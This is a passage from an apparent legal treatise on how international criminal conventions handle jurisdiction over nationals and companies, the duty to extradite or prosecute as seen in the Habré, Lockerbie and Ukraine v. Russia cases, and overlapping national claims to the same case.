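| France | Excludes acts outside any state's territory; otherwise requires a complaint from the victim or the host state |
| Israel | Requires that the host state punish the act and that the Attorney General approve |

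The United States explained that it has no "plenary jurisdiction" over its citizens' offences abroad. Federal law covers several of the convention's offences when Americans commit them abroad, but only in circumstances that affect particular federal interests. The United States therefore undertook to apply the clause "to the extent provided for under its federal law".

The clause therefore added nothing to American law. In its report recommending ratification, *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005), the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations concluded that the country needed no new legislation to carry out the treaty. The committee explained the reservation only in terms of American ships and aircraft, and its summary of Article 22 omits nationals. The reservation also isn't tied to federal law as it stood on a fixed date, so if Congress narrowed the statutes, the treaty duty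 would seem to shrink with them.

The United Kingdom similarly explained that it can extend its jurisdiction to acts abroad for most of the convention's offences, but not for fraud committed in Scotland, and that it has no general rule that would let it promise to do so in every case. Australia pointed to its constitution, which gives the federal parliament no general power to legislate on forgery, fraud or child abuse images. These states already prosecuted their nationals for some offences committed abroad and did not object to doing so, but they wanted to avoid promising more than their statutes allowed.

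Twelve out of 84 is one in seven, but the twelve include five of the seven members of the G7 group of large advanced economies, all except Germany and Italy. The list only partly fits the usual explanation that common-law countries are the ones that resist nationality jurisdiction. It includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but also Argentina, Chile, Belgium, France, Japan and Türkiye, whose law is mainly in codes. Several smaller common-law countries, including Ghana, Fiji and Sierra Leone, joined without any reservation to Article 22. They have accepted the full duty, though this does not prove that they have passed the laws to meet it.

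The reservations also weaken the drafters' case for omitting a special rule on satellites. That case relied partly on the clause's coverage of nationals' conduct outside any state's territory, and at least seven parties have since opted out of that coverage. Argentina, Canada, Chile and the United Kingdom rejected the whole clause, France expressly excluded this part of it, and Belgium and Israel require the act to be a crime in the country where it took place.

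Under the convention's saving clause, the United Kingdom can still try a Briton for hacking abroad if a British statute allows it. The other parties lose the right to complain if no statute does.

The Lanzarote Convention gives its parties less freedom. Article 25 allows reservations only to the duty to cover foreign residents, not to the basic duty to cover nationals. Of the 43 parties, 42 told the monitoring committee that they could prosecute nationals for offences abroad, and Cyprus later showed that it could too. The United Kingdom is a party to both treaties, so it has accepted for child abuse a duty that it refused for computer crime.

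### Who counts as a national

None of these treaties defines "national". International law largely leaves each state to decide who its nationals are, so the number of people a clause covers depends on the parties' citizenship laws.

A person with two nationalities counts as a national of both states, and the clauses make no exception for the state with which the person has weaker ties. If the programmer in D holds passports from A and C, both A and C must have the power to prosecute, even if the programmer inherited C's nationality from a grandparent and has never been to C. The Lanzarote Convention's partial exception for emigrants is a rare treaty provision that takes account of where a national lives.

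The Budapest clause covers only nationals, so it excludes stateless people. The 2005 trafficking convention requires parties to cover stateless people who habitually live in their territory, but the UN conventions on terrorist bombings, terrorism financing, organised crime and corruption only permit this. A stateless person who commits a crime abroad may therefore have no home state with a duty to act.

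Most suppression conventions leave foreign citizens who live in a country permanently out of the clause on nationals. However, Article 25(1)(e) of the Lanzarote Convention requires each party to establish jurisdiction over offences committed abroad by people who habitually reside in its territory. The Council of Europe explains that this rule was also aimed at sex tourism, but that parties may opt out because a resident's tie to the state is weaker than a national's.

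Many parties have not accepted or met this duty. In March 2022 eight of the 43 parties, including Germany, Poland and Switzerland, had a reservation on residents. The committee told another ten, including Italy, Spain and Turkey, that they lacked the necessary jurisdiction despite having made no reservation. A few went further than the treaty requires. According to the Council of Europe, Luxembourg can prosecute any foreigner present on its territory for these offences, wherever they took place, and Iceland's penal code applies to these offences whoever commits them. Such laws make it unnecessary to decide whether someone is a resident.

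Whether a clause covers someone who has changed nationality may depend on its wording. The Budapest clause applies "when the offence is committed" by a national, which suggests that the person must be a national at the time of the act. On that reading, the clause does not oblige A to establish jurisdiction over someone who hacked a computer in D as a citizen of D and became a citizen of A the following year. It would still cover someone who was A's citizen at the time and later renounced that citizenship. The torture convention applies "when the alleged offender is a national", and the present tense could mean that it covers the new citizen but not the former one.

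The Convention against Corruption specifies that an aircraft must be registered in the state "at the time that the offence is committed", but it does not specify when an offender must be a national. States have decided this for themselves. The German and French criminal codes, for example, both extend to people who became nationals after the act.

Dual criminality answers much of the objection that it is unfair to try people under the law of a country to which they did not yet belong, because the act was already a crime where they committed it and they could have known that. Covering new citizens also helps stop suspects from escaping prosecution by acquiring the nationality of a country that refuses to extradite its own people. The separate duty in Article 22(3) of the Budapest Convention covers this case too, since it depends on a refusal to extradite on the ground of nationality and not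 on when the person acquired it. But it arises only after another state has asked for extradition.

### Companies

A state may treat its companies as nationals, but the treaty clauses on nationals do not clearly oblige it to do so. Their wording suggests that the drafters had human beings in mind. The Budapest Convention refers to a suspect whom a party does not extradite as "him or her", and the Convention against Corruption mentions a "national" alongside a stateless person who has "his or her habitual residence" in the state.

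Article 12 of the Budapest Convention covers companies separately. It requires each party to ensure that legal persons, meaning organisations that can hold rights and duties, can be held liable for the treaty's offences. The Council of Europe sets out four conditions for this: someone committed one of the offences; they did so for the company's benefit; they hold a leading position in it, such as director; and they acted under a power to represent the company, take decisions for it or exercise control within it. A company must also be liable when an ordinary employee commits an offence for its benefit and a lack of supervision by its leaders made this possible.

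Liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, because some legal systems do not accept that a company can commit a crime. Whichever form a state chooses, the penalties must include fines or other monetary sanctions. The Lanzarote Convention has nearly the same article. Article 26 of the Convention against Corruption is looser. It requires parties to make legal persons liable for taking part in the treaty's offences, in line with the parties' own legal principles, and does not specify whose acts count as the company's.

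None of these articles mentions where the act takes place. Suppose a company organised in state A employs a sales director who is a national of state C. While in state D, the director hacks a rival firm's computer there to win a contract for the company. D has territorial jurisdiction, and C must be able to try the director if D punishes hacking. A has no duty to be able to try the director, who is not its national and did nothing on its territory, but it is unclear whether A must be able to fine the company.

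Article 12 can be read as requiring a state to hold companies liable for crimes their foreign staff commit abroad. It contains no territorial limit, and its purpose is to make companies answer for crimes that benefit them. That purpose would fail if companies could avoid liability by acting through foreign staff abroad.

The other reading starts from the fact that the company's liability depends on someone's offence. Article 12 refers to "a criminal offence established in accordance with this Convention", which means an offence that a party has created in its own law. If A's law against hacking does not apply to a foreigner in D, no one has committed an offence under A's law, and the company is not liable. The structure of the treaty gives this reading some support, because the duty to establish jurisdiction in Article 22 covers the offences in Articles 2 to 11 but not Article 12, the article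 on companies. The commentary on Article 12 describes the conditions for liability in detail and does not discuss acts abroad.

The broader reading fits the purpose better, but a government could rely on the narrower one in good faith. If it does, the company's liability at home depends on the nationality of the director it sends. If the director is from A, the clause on nationals applies to the director, and the company's liability can follow from the director's. If the director is from C, A may have no case against the director or the company. D can still proceed against the company, but the company may have no property there to seize.

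The separation also means that the duty to prosecute a person whom a state refuses to extradite cannot apply to a company, because a company cannot be extradited. Dual criminality is harder to apply too, since D may punish hacking by individuals but have no criminal liability for companies. The wording of Article 22 helps here, because the test is whether "the offence" is punishable where it took place, and the director's act is punishable there. The Convention against Corruption deals expressly with companies in its article on evidence, which requires parties to help each other in cases where a legal person may be liable, but not in its article on jurisdiction.

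The Terrorism Financing Convention is more specific about which companies a state must cover. Article 5 requires each party to be able to hold a legal entity "located in its territory or organized under its laws" liable when a person responsible for managing or controlling it has, in that capacity, committed the treaty offence. Because this duty depends on the company's link to the state and not on the manager's nationality, it is easier to argue that it extends to what the manager does abroad. But Article 5 does not mention acts abroad either, and Article 7, the treaty's jurisdiction clause, refers only to offences by a "national". Article 5 also covers only the acts of managers, so a company may fall outside it if a junior employee moves the money.

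The EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism addresses this problem by requiring each member state to establish jurisdiction when someone commits an offence "for the benefit of a legal person established in its territory". If a similar rule applied to the hacking case, A would have jurisdiction over the offence itself, even though a foreigner committed it abroad. The director's act would then be an offence under A's law, so the argument that the company has nothing to answer for would fail.

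For most other crimes, the EU lets member states choose whether to establish jurisdiction over offences committed for a company's benefit. A 2005 measure on attacks against computer systems included this ground in its main list, for companies with their head office in the state, but allowed members to opt out. The 2013 directive that replaced it only requires a member state to inform the European Commission if it decides to establish this kind of jurisdiction. The directives on money laundering (2018) and environmental crime (2024) do the same. Governments accepted a firm duty to cover their nationals in these directives, but were evidently less willing to accept one based on a company's benefit.

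The "benefit" formula gives a state power over foreigners whose only tie to it may be their employer, and its wording is open to dispute. "Benefit" probably refers to the purpose of the act and not its result, so a failed attempt to win a contract for the company would count. An employee who hacks a rival out of personal spite would not be covered, even if the company later profits. A clause on nationals, by contrast, applies whatever the offender's motive.

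## The duty to extradite or prosecute

A clause on nationals does not require any state to open a case, so most suppression conventions also require the state where the suspect is present to extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius described a similar choice between punishing a guilty fugitive and surrendering the fugitive to the state that requests it. The International Law Commission explains that modern treaties refer to prosecution instead of punishment because a court may acquit the suspect.

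The duty consists of several steps, most of which the International Court of Justice examined in a case about a former president of Chad.

### The steps, and where Senegal fell short

The International Court of Justice ruled on the duty to extradite or prosecute in *Questions Relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (Belgium v. Senegal, 2012). Andenas and Weatherall (2013), in *Questions Relating to the Obligation to Extradite or Prosecute*, describe the judgment as the court's first pronouncement on the duty.

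Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and his government's alleged crimes included torture, killings and enforced disappearances. After losing power, he received asylum in Senegal and settled in Dakar. In January 2000, seven Chadians and a victims' association filed a complaint against him in Dakar. An investigating judge charged Habré with aiding torture and crimes against humanity and placed him under house arrest. In July, the Dakar Court of Appeal stopped the proceedings because no Senegalese statute gave the courts jurisdiction over such acts.

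Other complainants, some of them Belgians of Chadian origin, went to court in Belgium. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, Belgium requested Habré's extradition in September 2005, and two months later the Dakar court ruled that he had immunity as a former head of state. Senegal then referred the matter to the African Union, which told Senegal to try Habré "on behalf of Africa". When Belgium sued in February 2009, nine years after the first complaint, no trial had begun.

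To prosecute, a state first needs a law that gives it jurisdiction over the suspect. Article 5(2) of the Convention against Torture requires each party to establish jurisdiction over any suspect in its territory whom it does not extradite. Senegal needed this presence-based jurisdiction to try Habré, because he was a Chadian accused of crimes in Chad and neither territorial nor nationality jurisdiction applied. Senegal passed such a law only in 2007, almost twenty years after the convention entered into force for it.

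If the information about a suspect justifies it, the state must then take them into custody or use other legal means to prevent their escape. Preventing escape matters because the duty to extradite or prosecute binds only the state where the suspect is, and the country they flee to may not be a party to the treaty. In 2009 Belgium asked the court to order Senegal to keep Habré under surveillance. Senegal promised at the hearing not to let him leave while the case was pending, and the court decided that the circumstances did not require an order.

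The state must also "immediately make a preliminary inquiry into the facts". The International Court of Justice held that this means collecting documents, witness statements and other evidence that may confirm or dispel the suspicion. The judge in Dakar had only established Habré's identity and informed him of the accusations, which was not enough. Senegal should have sought help from Chad and any other country where victims had complained. Belgium had offered its investigation file in 2007 and repeated the offer seven times, but Senegal never sent the formal request needed to obtain it.

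A state that detains a suspect must notify the other states with a claim to the case, such as the one where the crime took place and the suspect's home state. It must later report the findings of its inquiry and whether it intends to prosecute. Belgium told the court that this information allows those states to seek extradition if they need to.

The state must then extradite the suspect or submit the case for prosecution. The court held that submitting the case is the obligation, and extradition is an option that releases the state from it. Senegal therefore had to submit the case whether or not anyone had requested Habré's extradition. A state that chooses extradition must send the suspect to a country that has jurisdiction under the convention. The International Law Commission adds that deporting a suspect or handing the person over informally does not satisfy the duty, because these methods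 can bypass the protections of an extradition hearing. A state may also meet the duty by surrendering the suspect to a competent international tribunal, unless the treaty rules this out.

The convention sets no deadline for submitting a case for prosecution, but the court held that a state must act within a reasonable time. Senegal had cited the cost of the trial, the African Union's involvement and a 2010 ruling by a West African regional court that only a special international court could try Habré. The court accepted none of these as a justification and held that Senegal could not rely on gaps in its own law either. It found that Senegal had breached its duties to hold an inquiry and to submit the case, and that the second breach was continuing.

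Under the ruling, Senegal's duty covered only acts after 26 June 1987, when the convention began to bind it. This excluded acts from the first five of Habré's eight years in power, though Senegal was free to prosecute those too.

Senegal had also objected that none of the alleged victims was Belgian when the crimes took place. The court replied that each party owes these duties to all the others, so any party may complain of a breach. If a complaining state had to show a special interest, often no state could complain. This may be the most useful part of the judgment, since governments rarely have much reason to litigate for years over foreign victims, and the rule lets any willing party do so.

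A month after the judgment, Senegal and the African Union agreed to create special chambers within the Senegalese courts, with both Senegalese and foreign judges. In 2016 the chambers convicted Habré of torture, war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to life in prison. The duty had led to a conviction, but only after sixteen years and a lawsuit by another state.

### A duty to submit the case, not to convict

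Prosecutors decide whether to prosecute as they would for any other serious crime, so the state does not promise a trial or a conviction. The International Court of Justice traces this rule to the 1970 hijacking convention and explains that it protects the independence of national legal systems.

The same standard also protects suspects. Under Article 7(2) of the torture convention, prosecutors and courts may not accept weaker evidence because the crime took place abroad and the state's only link to it is the suspect's presence.

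Prosecutors can have good reasons to drop a case. The International Law Commission cites the example of Augusto Pinochet, the former president of Chile, who visited Amsterdam. Dutch prosecutors declined to charge him, and in January 1995 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no error in their decision. Pinochet might have had immunity, and any evidence would have been in Chile, with which the Netherlands had no arrangement for cooperation in criminal cases.

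A government that wants to protect a suspect can use this discretion by submitting the file and letting its prosecutors close it. Other states can object by comparing the decision with those made for ordinary serious crimes, for example if the same prosecutors regularly bring murder charges on similar evidence. But other states seldom see the file. Article 24(6) of the Budapest Convention helps a little by requiring the prosecuting state to report the outcome to the state that sought extradition.

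### Four families of clause

Treaties differ on whether extradition or prosecution comes first. A 2010 survey by the United Nations Secretariat sorted the clauses into four categories, and the International Law Commission adopted this classification.

| Model | Crimes covered | Main duty | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting convention of 1929 | One type of crime | Extradite | Prosecute after a refusal |
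| Regional extradition treaties, such as the European convention of 1957 | Crimes in general | Extradite, subject to exceptions | Prosecute after a refusal |
| Geneva Conventions of 1949 | Grave breaches of the laws of war | Search for suspects and bring them before the state's own courts | Hand them over to another party that has made out a prima facie case |
| Hague hijacking convention of 1970 | One type of crime | Submit the case to prosecutors | Extradite |

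Under the 1929 convention and its successors, the state where the crime took place is expected to request extradition and normally obtain it. Prosecution by the state holding the fugitive is a fallback for when that state cannot extradite, most often because the suspect is its national. The drafters knew that governments disagreed about extraditing nationals and about trying people for acts abroad, so they made jurisdiction over such acts optional. Several drug treaties, the last of them from 1971, follow this model.

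Regional extradition treaties work in a similar way, but their subject is extradition itself, and they regulate it in much more detail than prosecution.

The Geneva Conventions, which protect victims of war, reverse the order, putting prosecution before extradition. A party must look for people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing or torture of protected persons, and bring them before its own courts regardless of their nationality. This duty applies even if no other state has requested extradition. The party may hand a suspect over instead, but only to a state that has shown enough evidence to justify a trial.

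The Hague Convention of 1970 requires the state where a suspected hijacker is found to submit the case to its prosecutors if it does not extradite. The duty applies "without exception whatsoever and whether or not the offence was committed in its territory". Lawyers call this wording the Hague formula. The Commission estimates that about three-quarters of the relevant conventions drafted since 1970 follow it, including those on hostage-taking, torture and terrorist bombings.

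The Hague text leaves some doubt about whether a state must act before anyone has requested extradition. The words "if it does not extradite him" could mean that the state has refused a request, or only that the suspect is still there. The torture convention uses almost the same words. In 2006 the Committee against Torture, which monitors that treaty, concluded that the duty to prosecute does not depend on an earlier request, and the International Court of Justice agreed in 2012. On this reading, the suspect's presence is enough to trigger the duty. The judgment binds only Belgium and Senegal, but it is the best available guide to other treaties that use the formula.

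The Convention against Corruption and the Budapest Convention impose the duty to prosecute only after a refusal to extradite. In practice, this makes them closer to the 1929 model, although their clauses derive from the Hague formula and the Commission also lists them as following it. The Commission warns that many later treaties changed the formula's wording in ways that sometimes altered the obligation. It thought that trying to harmonise the clauses would be futile and advised reading each one separately.

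### Presence or refusal

If a national of state A bribes an official in state B, Article 44(11) of the United Nations Convention against Corruption (2005) requires A to submit the case for prosecution only when A has refused B's extradition request "solely on the ground that he or she is one of its nationals" and B then asks A to prosecute.

Article 42(3) ensures that A's courts have jurisdiction when this happens. Under Article 42(4), A "may" establish jurisdiction over any other suspect, including a foreigner, who is in A and whom A does not extradite. The torture convention makes this presence-based jurisdiction compulsory.

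Article 44(10) allows but does not require A to detain the manager if B asks, the circumstances justify it and the matter is urgent. Before refusing extradition, A must, where appropriate, consult B and give it a chance to present its views. Under Article 44(12), A can also meet its duty without trying the manager itself. If A's law allows it to surrender nationals only on condition that they return to serve their sentences, and B agrees, surrender on that condition is enough.

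The table compares the torture convention, under which the suspect's presence is enough to trigger the duty, with the Convention against Corruption. In each case the suspect is in state A and the crime took place in state B.

| Situation | Torture convention | Convention against Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to extradite its national because of nationality, and B asks for a prosecution | A must submit the case | A must submit the case |
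| A refuses because of nationality, but B does not ask for a prosecution | A must submit the case | No duty to submit |
| A refuses to extradite its national because it fears political persecution in B | A must submit the case | No duty to submit |
| The suspect is A's national, and no state requests extradition | A must submit the case | No duty to submit |
| The suspect is a foreigner, and A refuses extradition on any ground | A must submit the case | No duty to submit |
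| The suspect is a foreigner, and no state requests extradition | A must submit the case | No duty to submit |

The gap can be large when A refuses to extradite a foreigner. Suppose the manager's business partner, a citizen of C, helped arrange the bribe and has since moved to A. B requests extradition, but A has substantial grounds to believe that B wants to punish the partner for their political opinions. Article 44(15) allows A to refuse. The convention does not then require A to prosecute, even if the evidence of bribery is good, so the partner can stay in A without facing trial and without any state breaching the treaty.

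The word "solely" leaves another gap. If A gives two reasons for refusing to extradite its national, such as nationality and poor conditions in B's prisons, it can argue that it did not refuse solely because of nationality. B could reply that the second reason is a pretext, but this would be hard to prove.

Articles 22(3) and 24(6) of the Budapest Convention set out a similar duty, but Article 24(6) applies when a party refuses extradition because it considers that it has jurisdiction over the offence, as well as when it refuses because of the person's nationality. The Council of Europe's commentary mentions only refusals based on nationality. Under Article 24(6), a state that refuses to extradite a hacker because it claims jurisdiction cannot then ignore the other state's request to prosecute. If no state requests extradition, the Budapest Convention imposes no duty to prosecute either.

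There are reasonable arguments for requiring an extradition request before the duty to prosecute applies. A request shows that another government considers the case worth pursuing, and it gives prosecutors a contact for obtaining evidence. Without help from the state where the crime took place, a prosecution elsewhere may have little chance of success. Corruption and computer crime are also common, so if a suspect's presence alone triggered the duty, a country with many transit passengers might have to open a file on every one accused of bribery.

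But B will not make a request if its government is protecting the bribed official. Evidence can also come from elsewhere, as in the Habré case, where Belgium had built its own file. A treaty could limit the burden of a presence-based duty by confining it to the gravest offences, just as the Lanzarote Convention drops dual criminality only for certain crimes. The corruption treaty makes no such distinction. Neither a minister's theft of public funds nor a small bribe to a customs officer creates a duty to prosecute until another state asks.

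### Lockerbie and the state that keeps its own suspects

Letting the state that holds the suspects choose between extradition and prosecution causes trouble when other governments believe that state was behind the crime. On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. In November 1991 the United States and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifah Fhimah, whom they described as Libyan intelligence agents. The American and British governments demanded that Libya surrender them.

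Libya refused to surrender the men. Its law barred the extradition of nationals, and it said it had already placed the case before an examining magistrate. It was a party to the 1971 Montreal Convention on attacks against civil aircraft, which contains the Hague formula. In March 1992 it sued both countries in the International Court of Justice, arguing that the convention entitled it to prosecute the men itself and that the two governments were breaching the treaty by insisting on surrender and withholding their evidence.

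The argument appeared strong because the Hague formula contains no exception for a state that may have ordered the crime. But the treaty's drafters probably did not intend for the suspects' alleged employer to try them, and the United States and the United Kingdom took the dispute to the United Nations Security Council. On 31 March, three days after the court's hearings ended, the Council adopted Resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions on air travel and arms sales.

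Libya had asked the court for interim protection against such pressure. In April 1992 the court refused by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 of the UN Charter this obligation prevails over other treaties. In 1998 the court held that it had jurisdiction to hear Libya's claims under the Montreal Convention, but the parties ended the case by agreement in 2003, before the court had ruled on the merits of those claims.

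By then the trial had taken place. In 1999 Libya handed over the two men to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. In January 2001 the judges convicted al-Megrahi and acquitted Fhimah.

Lockerbie is weak authority on what the duty means, because the court did not reach that question. It does show that the Security Council can take away the choice between extraditing and prosecuting that a treaty gives to the state holding the suspects. This remedy depends on the Council being willing to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a smaller country in a similar dispute with one of them could not expect the same help.

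### Ukraine v. Russia and the duty to investigate

A state can also breach its duties before there is a case for prosecutors to consider. In 2017 Ukraine sued Russia in the International Court of Justice under the Terrorism Financing Convention of 1999 and a convention against racial discrimination. Ukraine alleged that Russia had failed to prevent and suppress the financing of armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The Library of Congress' *International Court of Justice Issues Decision in Terrorism Financing and Racial Discrimination* (2024) links the case to Russia's role in the events of 2014, including artillery attacks on civilians in the region and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17.

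Most of Ukraine's claims about terrorism financing failed, partly because of how the treaty defines the offence. According to ICTJ's *ICJ Rejects Most of Ukraine's ‘Terrorism’ Case Against Russia* (2024), the court held that the definition does not cover the means used to commit terrorism, such as weapons or training camps. Much of what Ukraine complained about was therefore outside the treaty.

Ukraine won on Article 9(1), which requires a state to investigate when it learns that someone alleged to have financed terrorism may be in its territory. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024), the judges found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had failed to investigate facts that Ukraine had sent it about alleged offenders. By ten votes to five, they rejected all of Ukraine's other claims under the financing convention, including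 one under Article 10, the convention's version of the Hague formula.

The split result matters for other treaties because a state that receives specific allegations must look into them, even if it turns out to have had no duty to bring anyone before a court. Otherwise it could avoid the duty to prosecute by never finding out whether there was anything to prosecute. Senegal lost on a similar point, but its suspect was a famous man living openly in the capital. Ukraine's claim concerned people who had "allegedly committed an offence", and Russia had to check the information even though it came from a hostile government.

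Ukraine's victory was narrow. An investigation can end without charges, and the court did not find that Russia had financed terrorism. The case also shows that the duty to extradite or prosecute is only as broad as the treaty's definition of the offence, even when the treaty imposes that duty "without exception whatsoever".

### Gaps in the treaties and the dispute over custom

Treaties do not always impose the strongest form of the duty for the worst crimes, so a hijacker could face a stricter treaty regime than someone who organised massacres in a civil war. In 2014 the International Law Commission found that no treaty imposed a duty to extradite or prosecute for most crimes against humanity. The main exception was enforced disappearance, which has had its own convention since 2006. The Geneva Conventions impose the duty for grave breaches, but not for other war crimes, including any committed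 in civil wars. The 1948 Genocide Convention provides only what the Commission called a rudimentary system of cooperation.

The Commission recommended that states use the Hague formula to close these gaps, and used it in its own 2019 draft on crimes against humanity. In May 2023, a group of states adopted a convention in Ljubljana that requires its parties to extradite or prosecute suspects for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

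The gaps would matter less if the duty were also part of customary international law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Members of the International Law Commission and the governments that commented on its work disagreed about whether it is. In 2011 Zdzislaw Galicki, who was leading the Commission's study, proposed an article under which the duty could arise from customary rules on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The *Final report* (2014) of the Commission's working group on the subject records that the proposal was poorly received. Critics accepted that custom prohibits certain crimes, but denied that the prohibition creates a duty to extradite or prosecute.

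The critics' reasoning seems right. A rule that every other country must prosecute a torturer is separate from, and more demanding than, a rule that forbids people to commit or order torture, so it needs its own support in what states do and believe to be law. The many treaties containing the duty are ambiguous evidence, since they may show either that states regard it as general law or that they thought it would not exist without a treaty.

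Belgium sought a ruling on the question in the Habré case. The court held that it had no jurisdiction over that part of the claim, because Belgium's diplomatic notes to Senegal had relied only on the torture convention and the two countries had no dispute about custom when the case began. Judge Abraham addressed the question anyway and found too little evidence of a customary duty to prosecute suspected war crimes or crimes against humanity on the basis of universal jurisdiction, even when the suspect is in the country. Judge Sur, whom Senegal had appointed for the case, also concluded that no such duty existed. Judges Cançado Trindade and Sebutinde stressed that the court had left the question open.

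The Commission also left open whether the duty is customary law, stating that its report should not imply that the duty had failed to become so or was not becoming so. But neither judge's opinion concerned bribery or computer crime, and the 2011 proposal did not name them. A state that wants another country to extradite or prosecute for those offences needs a treaty that requires it.

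## When several states claim the same case

The duty to extradite or prosecute is meant for suspects whom no state might otherwise try. Jurisdiction clauses can also cause the opposite problem, in which several states want to try the same person. States have concurrent jurisdiction when two or more of them may lawfully prosecute the same conduct. The committee that drafted the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime had instructions to avoid the first problem, which the Council of Europe called "negative" conflicts of jurisdiction, and to solve the second, which it called "positive" conflicts. Four of the five paragraphs in the convention's article on jurisdiction concern which states must or may have power over a crime, and the other is a single sentence on what to do if several states claim it.

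### More jurisdiction, more claims

Adding bases of jurisdiction closes gaps in prosecution but also makes competing claims more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose that each state with jurisdiction over a crime has a 30% chance of opening a case and decides independently. If only one state has jurisdiction, the offender has a 70% chance of avoiding prosecution. If four have it, that chance falls to 24%, but there is a 35% chance that at least two will pursue the same offender. The 30% is invented, and real governments influence each other. An investigation in one country often prompts another elsewhere, and a crime that one country never notices may go unnoticed in the others too. Extra jurisdiction therefore probably closes fewer gaps than this calculation suggests.

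Some bases of jurisdiction create far more overlap than others. Suppose a national of state A who lives in state D releases a virus that damages computers in forty other countries. D and those forty countries can all claim territorial jurisdiction, and a clause on nationals adds only A. Nationality therefore adds little to the overlap in computer crime. But when a crime is committed entirely in one foreign country, like the sales manager's bribe in state B, the clause on nationals adds a second claim to what would otherwise be a single one.

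Overlapping claims can cause problems even if only one state holds a trial. The Council of Europe mentions duplicated work, inconvenience for witnesses and competition between police forces. One state's arrests may also alert suspects whom another state is still watching.

### What the consultation clauses require

Many suppression conventions respond with a consultation clause, a provision telling states with concurrent jurisdiction to confer about who should act.

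| Treaty | When the duty arises | Aim | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Article 4(3) | More than one party has jurisdiction, and one of them asks to consult | To determine "the most appropriate jurisdiction for prosecution" | "shall" consult |
| Budapest Convention, Article 22(5) | More than one party claims jurisdiction | The same | "shall, where appropriate," consult |
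| Convention against Corruption, Article 42(5) | A party exercising its jurisdiction learns that another is investigating, prosecuting or trying the same conduct | To coordinate the parties' actions | "shall, as appropriate," consult |
| Terrorism Financing Convention, Article 7(5) | More than one party claims jurisdiction | To coordinate, especially on conditions for prosecution and on legal assistance | "shall strive" to coordinate |

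The OECD clause can apply before anyone has opened a case. If A and B both have jurisdiction over the bribe, either can ask to consult, and the other must agree. Under the United Nations Convention against Corruption, the duty to consult arises only once proceedings exist and another party knows about them. Article 46(4) allows authorities to pass on information without a request, but the convention does not require them to, so B could investigate A's sales manager for a year without telling A.

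Article 42(5) covers only jurisdiction under the article's first two paragraphs, so it also does not literally apply to a party whose jurisdiction over a foreigner rests on that person's presence. The separate duty to consult before refusing extradition narrows this gap.

Under the OECD and Budapest clauses, the talks seem meant to produce one prosecuting state. Under the other two, A and B could both prosecute and still comply, as long as they coordinated. The terrorism financing clause is the weakest, since it requires states only to try to coordinate. The OECD clause is the strongest, because a party that ignores a request to consult plainly breaches it.

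But even the OECD clause only obliges states to consult each other. None of the four clauses ranks competing claims, so they don't settle whether A's claim based on nationality is stronger than B's claim based on territory. They set no deadline, and they don't require either state to give way if the talks fail. An international court could find that a party had wrongly refused to consult, but these clauses would give it no rule for deciding which state should get the case.

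### Why the clauses leave the choice open

The Council of Europe's commentary explains that this flexibility exists because cases vary. Sometimes it works best for the states to choose a single place for the trial. In other cases, one state should prosecute some participants while other states pursue the rest. A rule that always gave the whole case to one state would prevent them from dividing it this way.

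The commentary also defends the words "where appropriate". They allow a party to protect its investigation and to skip consultation when there is nothing to discuss, for instance because the other state has confirmed that it does not plan to act.

Negotiators probably also had a political reason not to rank the claims. A ranking would have forced states that rely on territory and states that rely on nationality to agree on whose claim was better. The treaties' saving clauses, which preserve other kinds of domestic jurisdiction, suggest that negotiators wanted to avoid that argument.

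Without a ranking of claims, much depends on who holds the suspect and the evidence. Article 46 of the Convention against Corruption lets a state postpone legal assistance that would interfere with its own investigation, and refuse assistance that would harm its "essential interests". It must consult the requesting state before doing either. If A has the manager, but B has the tender documents and wants to hold the trial itself, B can use these provisions to delay A's case.

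### Transferring a case

If A and B agree that A should try the manager, B has to give A's prosecutors the results of its investigation in a form they can use. States can arrange this through a transfer of proceedings, in which one state asks another to take over a case the first has begun, sends the file, and suspends or drops its own proceedings if the other accepts. The case can also reach A's prosecutors through the duty to submit a case for prosecution when extradition is refused, but only after B has requested the manager's extradition and A has refused.

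Under Article 47 of the Convention against Corruption, parties "shall consider" transferring proceedings when this would serve the proper administration of justice, in particular when several jurisdictions are involved and a transfer would concentrate the prosecution. The article provides no procedure and no deadline for a reply, and it does not give the receiving state jurisdiction. If A has never extended its bribery law to its nationals abroad, B may have no state to transfer the case to, which is a practical drawback of making nationality jurisdiction optional.

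A 1972 Council of Europe convention deals with that difficulty by giving the receiving state power to prosecute offences under the requesting state's law, provided the act would also be a crime under its own law. Only about half of the EU's members joined it. In November 2024 the EU adopted its own regulation, which applies from 1 February 2027. The authority proposing a transfer must consider the interests of suspects and victims and must usually ask for their views. The receiving authority has 60 days to decide, extendable by 30, and suspects and victims can challenge its acceptance in court. In certain cases the regulation also gives the receiving state jurisdiction it would otherwise lack, for instance after it has refused on specified grounds to surrender the suspect.

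The regulation supplies the deadlines and procedure that Article 47 lacks, but transfers still depend on agreement between the states. No state has to offer a case to another, and the receiving state has several grounds for refusing it.

### Eurojust's criteria

Under an EU framework decision of 2009, an authority that has reason to think another member state is pursuing the same person for the same facts must contact its counterpart there. The counterpart must reply, whereas the Convention against Corruption lets a state stay silent. If there are parallel proceedings, the two authorities must consult on how to avoid their harmful effects.

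The framework decision requires states to share information and consult each other, but it sets no binding criteria for choosing which state takes the case, according to *Conflicts of Jurisdiction and using Eurojust*, a chapter in the European Criminal Bar Association's handbook for defence lawyers. The chapter calls the EU's legal framework on the subject "very underdeveloped".

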